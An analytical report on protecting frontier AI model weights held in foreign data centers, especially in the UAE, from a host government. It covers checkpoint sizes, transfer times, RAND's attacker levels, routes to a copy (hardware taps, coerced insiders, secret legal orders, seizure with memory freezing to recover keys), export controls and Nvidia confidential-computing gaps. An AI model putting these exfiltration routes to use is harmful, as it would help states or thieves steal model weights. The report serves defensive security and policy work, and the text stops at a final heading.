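# Can model weights trained in a foreign data center be kept from the host government?

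## What the host government could take, and how

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights, and afterwards anyone who has them and suitable chips can run the model. When a US company trains a frontier model (one at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time) in another country, the weights are created on machines there that run on local electricity and are subject to local courts and police. That country's government, the host state, may want a local copy, meaning a usable set of the weights that it holds without the developer's consent.

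Developers can try to keep the weights from the host government by using chips designed to keep data secret even from whoever operates the machine, by encrypting the stored weights and keeping the keys somewhere else, or by moving the model to their home country before the last stages of training. How well these measures work depends on what is in the data center and how the host would try to take it.

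### Weights, checkpoints and their size

Training has two main phases. In pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in huge amounts of text and other data, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a finished product, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. Running the model to get answers is called inference.

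*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND, explains why a thief would target the weights first. Reproducing them requires the chips, data and methods of the original training run. A thief who has the weights needs only enough chips for inference and the model's architecture (its internal layout), which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND's figures at the time were a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 and less than half a cent to run a model for a thousand tokens (about 750 words).

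A model with one trillion weights, or parameters, takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight. A trillion parameters is a realistic size, since *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a paper on training methods, lists the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion and reports tests on an unnamed in-house model with 2 trillion.

A run in progress has to keep much more than the weights. Most large runs use an algorithm called Adam to decide how far to move each weight. For every weight, Adam stores two running averages, one of the recent nudges and one of their squares. It also works from a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, because many nudges are too small to register at 16 bits. The averages and the precise copy are called the optimizer state. The usual byte count comes from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into memory. It counts 4 bytes for the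 precise copy and 4 for each average, or 12 in all. The weights themselves add 2 bytes, for a total of 14 per parameter. *FastPersist* (2024) uses the same figure for the size of a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's state.

A full checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model is typically about 14 TB, or 12 TB if the run omits the 16-bit copy and regenerates it later by rounding. MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI benchmarks, puts the checkpoint of its trillion-parameter test model at 15 TB, of which 13.2 TB is optimizer state. Slides from OpenSFS (2026) give 18 TB for the same benchmark. *M+Adam* (2026) lists training recipes that keep only 6 to 8 bytes per parameter.

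Most of that data is of little use to a thief, who needs only the 2 TB of weights to run the model. The optimizer state is for resuming the interrupted training run exactly where it stopped, and *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that resuming without it can cause large spikes or noisy updates. A host that only wants to adapt a stolen model can start with a fresh optimizer, as people routinely do when fine-tuning openly published models.

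Two terabytes of weights is 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second could move them in 160 seconds and a 14 TB checkpoint in about 19 minutes, though both would take somewhat longer in practice because no link runs at its full rate throughout. The host government could also copy them to a solid-state drive without using the network. *Take a Break* (Mazzie, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the memory maker Micron, compared drives of 7.68 TB and 60 TB. The smaller one could hold three copies of the weights, and the larger one four full checkpoints. RAND argued in 2024 that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to monitor or prevent, which is a fair point about theft over the internet but hardly applies to someone who can walk up to the rack.

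The host government will also have many copies to choose from. The chips in a large training run work in lockstep, so one failure stalls all of them, and Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 failures in 54 days on about 16,000 chips. Developers therefore save checkpoints often. MLCommons calculates that a cluster of that size needs 155 a day and one of 100,000 chips needs 967. Mazzie's newer estimate for the larger cluster is 2,000 to 2,500 a day. Some checkpoints go to drives inside the machines and some to shared storage. RAND lists forgotten training checkpoints among the less secure copies that thieves look for.

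### Where ordinary encryption stops

Security engineers distinguish data at rest (on a drive), in transit (moving between machines) and in use (while a processor works on it). Ordinary encryption protects data well in the first two states. Without the key, a stolen drive of encrypted weights is useless, and so is a recording of encrypted traffic.

Traffic matters because reinforcement learning repeatedly sends the weights between machines. One group of machines updates the weights while another uses the latest version to attempt tasks. In the system that *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes, the trainer sends about 260 gigabytes of weights to the inference machines after every step, which takes 18.6 seconds on average. The two groups can be at different sites. *NeMo-DCR* (2026) cuts the time to update a trillion-parameter model in a separate cluster from 87.5 minutes to between 150 and 300 seconds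 by sending only what has changed. According to the same paper, the company Fireworks rebuilds the full model in every region where such machines run, so there is a full copy to steal in each one.

Weights are hardest to protect while they are in use, because arithmetic on numbers scrambled by ordinary encryption yields nonsense, and the machine has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes this as the gap left by encryption at rest and in transit. *Confidential computing*, from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), makes the same point about data that a cloud service processes in clear text. In an AI data center, the readable weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the memory packaged with each AI chip, throughout a training run. Confidential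 computing tries to close the gap in hardware, but in mid-2024 RAND still considered it too immature for production.

Encrypted drives have a related weakness. The machine must get the key from somewhere to read its own storage, so an attacker on site can try to steal the key. RAND says that encryption alone does not stop someone with physical access, who can install a device or a program and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data. Many experts doubt that anyone could leak whole models through side channels, such as a chip's power consumption or radio emissions, because these carry too little information. But a side channel might carry enough to leak the key, which is typically 256 bits long and decrypts a file of 16 trillion bits.

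### RAND's scale of attackers

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the same 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and compiled 38 attack vectors, distinct techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. They range from guessing passwords to military takeover. RAND then defined five classes of attacker by the effort behind a single operation, and five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop the corresponding class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same classes to the theft of research ideas.

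| Level | Attacker it should stop | Upper end of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state services, standard operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

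RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". SL5 has since become a design target, including in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, and an SL5 standard followed in 2026. The experts agreed less about the upper levels than the table suggests. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others said that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

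A bigger problem for a data center abroad is that most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign nation trying to copy the weights in secret. RAND itself says developers will have a "significantly harder time" if they are based in a country whose intelligence services use state power at home.

RAND's classes rank attackers by people, time and money, and a foreign spy service uses most of these to gain access that the host government already has. RAND lists legal cover and the ability to intercept communications as resources of the top two classes, but even a state with mediocre hackers has both within its own borders. RAND also rates physical break-ins as risky for the attacker because the police may catch the intruders, and here the host government controls the police. Guards, visitor logs and sweeps for hidden devices protect a site only if the guards can refuse entry to anyone,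 including state officials. RAND expects that a developer will probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5. A US developer can ask its own government for that help at home, but the security services with authority over a foreign site belong to the state it is trying to keep the weights from.

It is therefore more useful to ask which route a state would take as a host than where it falls on the scale, because its place there is a weak guide to what it could do.

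### Four routes to a copy

A host that wants the weights and also wants the data center to stay open will probably prefer covert theft. It needs a way onto the machines and a way to get 2 TB out. A foreign thief usually has to send the data out over the network, where the hardware limits on outgoing data that RAND recommends from SL4 upward would slow the theft. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take more than 18 days instead of 160 seconds. The host can send a technician instead. RAND's examples show how little equipment physical attacks can take. Thieves posing as overnight cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at a London branch of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, and a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer costs $180. The host's people would not need a disguise, because local workers have to service the cooling anyway. The developer would probably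 not notice for a long time, if ever. According to RAND, most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Frequent hardware inspections by people the host did not choose seem the best chance of finding a tap.

The host can also pressure people with access, if it knows who they are and has something to threaten or offer them. It can jail an employee or go after their family. RAND notes that recruiters often start by asking for a small favor, such as copying one file, and later use it as blackmail. They may also lie about whom they work for. The landlord is easier to pressure than the developer's own staff because it depends on the state for permits and power, and it may control the doors, cameras and cooling. A heating and cooling contractor can be a way in, as it was for the thieves who took the financial data of 110 million customers of the US retailer Target. A state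 that invests in the project can also push for arrangements that include legitimate access. An employee who copies weights through the normal software leaves a log entry, but the developer may have no record of a landlord letting a stranger into the machine hall at night.

The host could also use a legal order, which requires less stealth and less cruelty. The host needs a law that covers the request and a person or company within its jurisdiction who can comply. RAND points out that companies often give a few people emergency access to all the relevant keys, for administrative or legal reasons, and that this access bypasses the other defenses. The host would naturally direct an order to one of these people. If the host serves the order on the developer, the developer knows about it and can contest it in the host's courts, or refuse and leave its local staff to face the consequences. If the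 order goes to the landlord or a local operator and the law allows a secrecy clause, the developer may never hear of it. An order can't produce keys that nobody in the country has, which is a reason to keep them abroad, but doing so doesn't protect weights already decrypted in memory. The host can also easily combine these routes, for example by using a secret order to get the technician with the cable into the data center.

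The host government could seize the data center by force. RAND recounts that on the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Any government can do this to a building on its territory. RAND expects a military takeover to be enormously costly and to provoke retaliation, but that assessment concerns one state attacking a site in another. The developer would know within minutes. If the keys are abroad, it can refuse to release them again, and once the machines lose power, their memory is lost and the soldiers have only encrypted drives. The host would therefore want to keep the power on and have an administrator at hand, or bring specialists who can freeze the memory chips with liquid nitrogen and recover the keys before the contents fade. With a cooperative administrator and a fast link, it would need less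 than three minutes to copy the weights.

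## American AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates

In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the American AI companies' main local partner is G42, an Abu Dhabi firm. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the government would hardly need to pressure G42 as the data centers' landlord. Microsoft made a deal with G42 in 2024 to bring advanced American AI to the country, and OpenAI followed in 2025 with plans for a much larger site.

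Cheap electricity and fast construction attract American companies to the UAE. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a forecast that the country will be able to generate 26.6 gigawatts in 2030 and will use only 21.2 at home. The report's four authors visited the UAE in October 2024. Large US cloud and AI companies said that nearly all of them would find sites there at least as attractive as sites in the United States, as long as Washington kept approving chip exports quickly.

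### Who owns, runs and guards the sites

Khazna builds data centers for Microsoft and leases them out. As of 2021, G42 owned 60% of it, and the other 40% belonged to e&, a state-owned telecoms company that works with both Microsoft and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. When CSIS wrote, G42 and Khazna were building three sites for Microsoft, two of 30 megawatts and one of 100, with room for the equivalent of nearly 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Microsoft and G42 later announced another 200 megawatts, again through Khazna, according to Zawya's *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE’s digital future with major data centre expansion*.

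Microsoft operates the machines. In a November 2025 blog post, it said it had almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, of 40 nationalities, including nearly 100 engineers. It's less clear who employs the guards. Documents that G42 gave to the CSIS team list staff vetting and campus security among G42's own procedures, which suggests that staff of G42, the landlord, control at least the outer gate.

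Stargate UAE is a separate, larger project. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank, with the first 200 megawatts expected in 2026. G42 is to build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The cluster is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus, which G42 leads. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops. They would be close by if someone seized the building, but they have no authority over who enters it day to day.

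### Training or inference?

Microsoft's sites seem to be for inference. Executives from Microsoft and G42 described them that way to CSIS, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October 2024 that the company was turning away customers who wanted raw chips for training. Microsoft wrote in its 2025 post that it uses its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own. Taken literally, this means that finished weights of closed American models (those whose weights the developer doesn't publish) are already in the country. The only training that Microsoft mentions is much smaller in scale. Its Abu Dhabi lab helps researchers build models for languages with little digital text, such as some spoken in Malawi and Uganda.

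OpenAI did not say whether Stargate UAE would train models or only run them. Its phrase "frontier-scale compute capacity" could cover either, but the uses it listed were ChatGPT for everyone in the UAE and computing for people within 2,000 miles. G42 executives told CSIS that they hoped to build about five gigawatts of data center capacity in the country, mostly for running models. These statements neither announce frontier training in the UAE nor rule it out.

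A site that only runs models still holds the finished model, which is worth more to a thief than a base model partway through training. Training and inference can also overlap. If a developer split reinforcement learning between sites and put only the machines that attempt tasks in Abu Dhabi, the work there would look like inference, but the site would still receive each new version of the model.

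### The "vault within a vault"

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. A month later, Smith told Reuters that a second phase of the deal could include exporting model weights, with no firm timeline (*Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, Free Malaysia Today). No US regulation restricted the export of AI models at the time, and the contract's safeguards were not public.

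Smith acknowledged that nobody could encrypt weights while a chip was using them, and estimated that the promising methods were at least a year away. (Nvidia's confidential computing is now the main candidate.) Microsoft was therefore considering alternatives, including what Smith called a "vault within a vault". It would physically separate the parts of a data center that hold AI chips and weights from the rest of the building and restrict who could enter them.

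Such a vault would help most against covert theft. Khazna's technicians could repair the cooling plant without going near a rack, and anyone who wanted to plug in a drive would have to get past a door that Microsoft controlled. It would do much less against a legal order or a squad of soldiers, since the UAE government would still have authority over the site. The vault's security would also depend on who made the lock, who installed the cameras and who is allowed in during a fire.

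As another safeguard, the contract let Microsoft impose financial penalties on G42, enforce them through arbitration in London and seize assets in many countries. Microsoft could do this without going through Emirati courts, which is an advantage. Because a member of the ruling family controls G42, the threat of penalties might also make the government hesitate to steal the weights. But the penalties fall on the company, and the state is not a party to the contract. Microsoft would also have to discover the theft and prove to an arbitrator that G42 was involved.

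It is unclear whether Microsoft ever built the vault. The CSIS report describes a tour of a working Microsoft site but doesn't mention a vault, and neither does Microsoft's 2025 post. The post does describe the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is a contract between Microsoft and G42. It requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and checks on customers. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), Smith credited the company's chip licenses to its efforts on cybersecurity and physical security, but he also gave no details. Microsoft may have good reasons to withhold them, but outsiders can't count the vault as a safeguard without evidence that it exists.

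Another Emirati product does use confidential computing, but the UAE relies on it to keep its own data secret from the United States, whose companies run the machines. Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary, sells government agencies and regulated industries a "sovereign cloud" built on Microsoft's confidential computing service. Under the CLOUD Act, a US court can order American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. G42 told CSIS that if Microsoft received such an order for Emirati data, the US government would get only encrypted text. A US developer would need the same kind of protection against the UAE, which is harder to achieve because the UAE controls the building and could physically tamper with the hardware.

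### What the CSIS visitors could check

The CSIS authors toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna built for Microsoft. The UAE government paid travel costs for some members of the delegation, but not for those from RAND, and had no say in the report.

G42 and Microsoft representatives said that security there matched US commercial standards. G42 listed more than 100 controls that it had voluntarily adopted from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security measures, along with extra checks on customers who train frontier models. The paper found no evidence against these claims and considered them plausible, but could not fully verify them. How well a control works often depends on technical details that the documents didn't give. Visitors on a tour can see the fences and badge readers, but they can't tell who holds the administrator passwords or whether someone has altered a server's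 firmware, the low-level software that starts it.

G42 also told the visitors that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 to $2 billion, and Microsoft officials said their own staff had watched Huawei equipment being removed. CSIS remained wary, partly because G42's Chinese investments had reportedly gone to Lunate, another fund that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees.

CSIS and most other Americans were worried about theft by China, with the UAE as a possible way in. Much of the evidence from the visit loses its value if the UAE itself is trying to steal the weights. A list of 100 security controls is reassuring when the company applying them wants to keep the intruder out, but G42 would be applying them against its own chairman's government. CSIS also cites reporting by *Wired* on years of covert hacking and surveillance by the Emirati government and a state-controlled company, DarkMatter. DarkMatter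 dissolved after a public scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. The state therefore has experience with covert hacking and surveillance, and some of the people who know how to run such operations may now work for G42.

Commercial security mostly aims to stop criminals and privacy breaches, and CSIS doubted that it would stop a government anywhere, including in the United States. CSIS asked Washington to specify what additional security it wanted, and where.

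### The US rule on weights that never took effect

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models.

The threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token of text, so a trillion-parameter model that uses all its weights on every token would cross the line after about 17 trillion tokens:

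10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

Above that line, exporting closed weights to any country or passing them to someone else within a foreign country required a license. BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule had exceptions.

The AI Diffusion Rule also covered weights that had never been in the United States. US export law can apply to a foreign-made product if US technology played a large enough part in making it, and BIS extended this principle to model weights. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* applies it to weights from a "plant" outside the country, a term taken from rules for factories and used here for a data center full of advanced chips. The developer of a closed model trained on such chips in Abu Dhabi could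 therefore have needed a US license before giving the weights to G42.

This would have mattered a lot for agreed transfers but less for theft, since a government that takes weights by stealth or force would not apply for a license. The guidance that came with the rule also focuses on agreed transfers. *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes a new warning sign for American cloud companies: a foreign firm's US subsidiary that has them train an advanced model and then takes the weights.

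The rule's security requirements for data centers addressed the problem more directly. They applied to "validated end users", operators that BIS approves in advance to receive chips without a license for each shipment. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), these operators' baseline security obligations were to begin on January 15, 2026, while compliance with most of the rest of the rule was due by May 15, 2025. On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

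The rule's text remained in the regulations for another year and a half. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it on November 19, 2026, and confirmed that the bureau had never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the removal included 4E091, the control list's classification for model weights. The list now has no entry specifically for model weights, wherever the developer trained them.

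### Which conditions still bind

Any protection US export law gave to weights in the UAE after May 2025 came indirectly, through licenses for the chips. Under the Biden administration, Microsoft had obtained licenses for the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. In September 2025 it obtained licenses for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, based on what it called "updated and stringent technology safeguards". Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the Commerce Department also approved exports of 35,000 newer Nvidia chips to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, with security and reporting requirements.

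The papers that G42 showed to CSIS in 2024 contain the fullest public description of such terms. They mention inspections, security monitoring, record keeping, restrictions on dealing with blacklisted parties and a duty to report violations to BIS. These conditions apply to hardware, but a lock or an inspector that protects a chip also partly protects the weights in its memory. Inspections may be the most valuable condition because they bring in someone the host did not choose.

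In July 2026 Washington largely dropped the need for those licenses. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published on July 14 and effective from July 10, moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the category for close US allies. It did not open the door to everyone. BIS kept the license requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE and exempted a list of approved recipients:

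| Recipient in the UAE | License for advanced AI chips | Limits of the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and Core42 | Not needed | Expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not needed | No end date |
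| Everyone else | Needed | May ask BIS for a place on the list |

The first row is the most relevant to the risk of a local copy. Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them on, and the agencies most likely to want a copy, including the military, can now buy those chips without Washington's approval. It is unclear how valuable a copy would be to them, but a shortage of legally available chips will no longer be their main obstacle.

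New shipments to approved recipients no longer need a license, so they carry no license conditions. Just Security also treats the limits in the earlier licenses as lapsed. It argues that weights may become harder to protect from cyber theft as a result, because the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disagrees and says the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

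Even for companies on the list, the exemption does not lift US restrictions based on who will use an item and for what. In November, BIS added one of these restrictions that matters in the UAE. A data center anywhere in the world now needs a license to use advanced US chips if it provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 H100s reach it. Before this rule, US export controls did not stop data centers from renting computing power to such customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

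The November rule therefore closes much of the gap that Just Security saw in the July rule, at least for Chinese customers who rent chips openly. It does not affect what the Emirati government does inside the UAE. The controls have also become stricter for chips than for weights. Anthropic, for example, is not on the approved list, so it would need a license to send its own advanced chips to the UAE, but it would not need a weight-specific license to put its models in a Microsoft data center there.

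The contract between Microsoft and G42 did not depend on the Diffusion Rule, so its standards and audits should continue. The contract may now be the most specific security commitment left at Microsoft's sites. OpenAI's announcement of Stargate UAE mentions close coordination with the US government but gives no security terms.

### When the operator can't get in

American companies in the Gulf have already lost the use of some of their machines to military attacks rather than seizure by a host government. In March 2026, during the war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). In April, Iran also published a video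 that threatened Stargate UAE and included a map of where it said the complex was.

Reuters did not report that anyone took data from the damaged buildings. But an operator can lose access within minutes and not regain it for months. During that time, local firefighters, soldiers and repair crews may be inside when the operator's staff are not. If the power also fails, the weights are fairly safe, for the same reasons as in a seizure by soldiers. They are at greater risk if the staff evacuate and the machines keep running. A developer should be able to shut the machines down and revoke their keys from abroad. The machines should also shut themselves down if they lose contact, because an attack that drives out the staff may cut the network too.

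The Emirati response may add to the difficulty. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials were revising plans for the five-gigawatt campus. Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centers across the country, perhaps with some underground. Two said officials were considering sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. The first phase would go ahead at the original site with extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

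More sites mean more entrances to guard and probably more copies of the weights. The designers are also considering interceptors, jamming equipment and more backup power. The state's armed forces handle air defense, so a developer that wants protection from missiles may have to accept the host's soldiers at or near its buildings. Extra backup power would keep customers online after a strike, but readable weights would also stay in memory longer after the operator had left.

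### Would Abu Dhabi risk it?

The best reason to trust the arrangement is that the UAE has a lot to lose. It wants new American chips and models every year, and if it were caught with one stolen model, it could lose access to all the later ones. Emirati officials told CSIS they had put "all our eggs in one basket" with the United States. G42 gave up Chinese hardware to secure the arrangement, and one of its executives complained that the cost of complying with security rules was driving customers away. American staff run the machines at Microsoft's sites, and US defense contractors reportedly audit them, so a thief would have to get past people who don't work for the host government. Microsoft argues that if the Americans stayed out, Chinese companies would supply the infrastructure and the United States would have no influence over it.

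This is a good reason to think the UAE would not seize the weights openly, since the seizure would be public. It is less reassuring about secret copying, because fear of punishment only deters a government that expects to be caught. Most of the visible security effort has gone into keeping China out, and it is hard to say how likely an American auditor would be to notice the UAE secretly intercepting data.

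The UAE also has a motive to take the weights. A senior presidential adviser, Faisal Al Bannai, said in 2024 that the country was building its own AI platforms alongside its American partnerships, as "something that we control, we own". Technology and business people in the UAE told CSIS that the Emirati models performed poorly compared with American ones. Frontier weights would be a tempting shortcut, or at least insurance in case a US president cuts off the supply. Officials complained to CSIS about this kind of instability in American policy. They also said that the US lead in technology was the main reason they were willing to break with China on AI, so their loyalty could weaken if the US lost that lead.

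The United States also has less leverage than it did when CSIS visited. It could then hold up the next shipment of chips if it had concerns, whereas now it would have to remove a recipient from the approved list, a more dramatic step against a partner that supported it in a war. Just Security doubts that the United States got much in return, and notes that Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy. A later administration could reverse the policy, but the chips would already be in the country.

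G42 and Core42 must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply to BIS to keep their status, and Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. That would give the US government more authority over the data centers' landlord, and perhaps another chance to demand inspections, but Abu Dhabi would still control the police and the army.

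## Nvidia's confidential computing and how far it covers training

Contracts and locked doors do little to stop a government that controls the police. Confidential computing should protect weights better, because its designers assume that whoever runs the machine might try to steal the data on it. A developer can also check from abroad that the protection is on before sending anything valuable.

Nvidia first offered confidential computing on the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from its Hopper generation. GPUs are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The next two generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, also have it. It works well for running a finished model on a single server. On Hopper and Blackwell, it does not yet work at full speed for frontier training, in which thousands of GPUs in different servers constantly exchange data.

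### A protected session, step by step

At the factory, Nvidia burns a private key into tiny fuses on each chip. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), Nvidia keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private one. Only the chip can then sign with its private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. To pass off a fake GPU as real, a host would have to extract the key from a genuine chip.

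When the machine starts, the GPU checks that Nvidia has signed each piece of firmware before running it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the sequence on an H100. A small security processor starts first and checks the firmware of a second processor, which manages the GPU. A third processor, SEC2, then handles many of the tasks in confidential mode. An administrator can switch that mode on or off, but the change takes effect only after a reset, which blocks access to the GPU's memory until the firmware has erased it.

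The GPU can't protect the data alone, because a CPU loads the model and sends the GPU its instructions. The CPU therefore needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the machine's administrators can't read. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both run the developer's software in a confidential virtual machine, a separate computer defined in software, and encrypt its memory with a key that the host's operating system never receives.

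Next, Nvidia's driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU establish a shared secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties arrive at the same secret over a line that others can listen to. From this secret they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys on the H100.

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly. To send it data, the driver encrypts the data again with one of the session keys and puts it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies it from there over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and other devices, and decrypts it. Each message carries a tag that reveals tampering. Both ends also count messages, so an attacker can't record one and resend it later.

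Before starting work, the developer asks for attestation, a signed report of what hardware and software is running. The request contains a fresh random number so that the host can't answer with an old report. The GPU's report can hold 64 measurements, which are short fingerprints of its firmware and settings. A verifier compares them with the values Nvidia publishes for each release and checks that Nvidia hasn't revoked the chip's certificate. The CPU supplies a similar report on the virtual machine. The developer should send in secrets, such as the key to the encrypted weights, only after these steps, as Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes.

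The weights then move into the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the GPU computes on them in unencrypted form. Most of the HBM becomes a protected region, and a firewall on the chip blocks the CPU and other devices from accessing it. The engines that copy data out of this region encrypt the data first. At the end of the session, the GPU erases the region and destroys the keys.

If all this works, an administrator with full control of the host's operating system sees only encrypted data, and a court order to the landlord would yield only encrypted data too. But the attestation report covers only firmware and settings, so it can't show whether someone has soldered a probe to the circuit board.

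### What each generation encrypts

| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted | Encrypted | Protected |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink between GPUs | Plaintext in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted for up to eight GPUs | Encrypted across 72 GPUs |
| HBM | Access control only | Access control only, as far as is known | Unclear |
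| Network between servers | Direct path to GPU memory blocked | Direct path to GPU memory blocked | No announced coverage beyond the rack |

The largest gap on Hopper is NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. In 2023 Nertney listed NVLink among the connections an attacker might tap, and wrote that anything entering or leaving the GPU had to be encrypted. But the mode Nvidia later released for servers with eight Hopper GPUs sends NVLink traffic unencrypted. Nvidia said it made the change to improve performance.

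In the thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* on Nvidia's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attacker could therefore read that traffic. The reply confirmed that one could and called the design an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security". It added that the attacker would need a rare protocol analyzer and would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice. These obstacles would stop most criminals, but a government with its own electronics laboratory and months of access would probably get past them.

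Blackwell closes this gap inside a server. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes NVLink encryption among up to eight GPUs assigned to one virtual machine. The feature seems to have reached customers somewhat later, since release notes from the same month (Nvidia, 2025) listed only a single-GPU mode for the B200, a Blackwell GPU. By mid-2026, outside teams had the multi-GPU mode running.

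One of those teams, Yin and Wang (2026) of the confidential-computing company Phala, describes in *The Serialized Bridge* how it divided a server of eight B300s, a later Blackwell GPU, among separate virtual machines. The team also found that attestation doesn't cover Fabric Manager, the software on the host that decides how the NVLink switches route traffic. A developer can therefore verify the GPUs but has to trust the host about the routing. Encryption should limit what the host could learn by misrouting traffic. Nvidia's software for Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage servers, is less flexible. It requires all the GPUs in a multi-GPU setup to go to one confidential virtual machine, according to Nvidia's *Release Notes*.

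Vera Rubin extends the protected area from a server to a rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 contains 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and Nvidia lists it as in full production. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a partner's copy of an Nvidia article, describes it as the first TEE to span a whole rack, which implies that Blackwell's 72-GPU racks lack this coverage. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes protection across the CPUs, the GPUs and all the NVLink connections, "with every bus encrypted in transit".

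### Are the weights encrypted in GPU memory?

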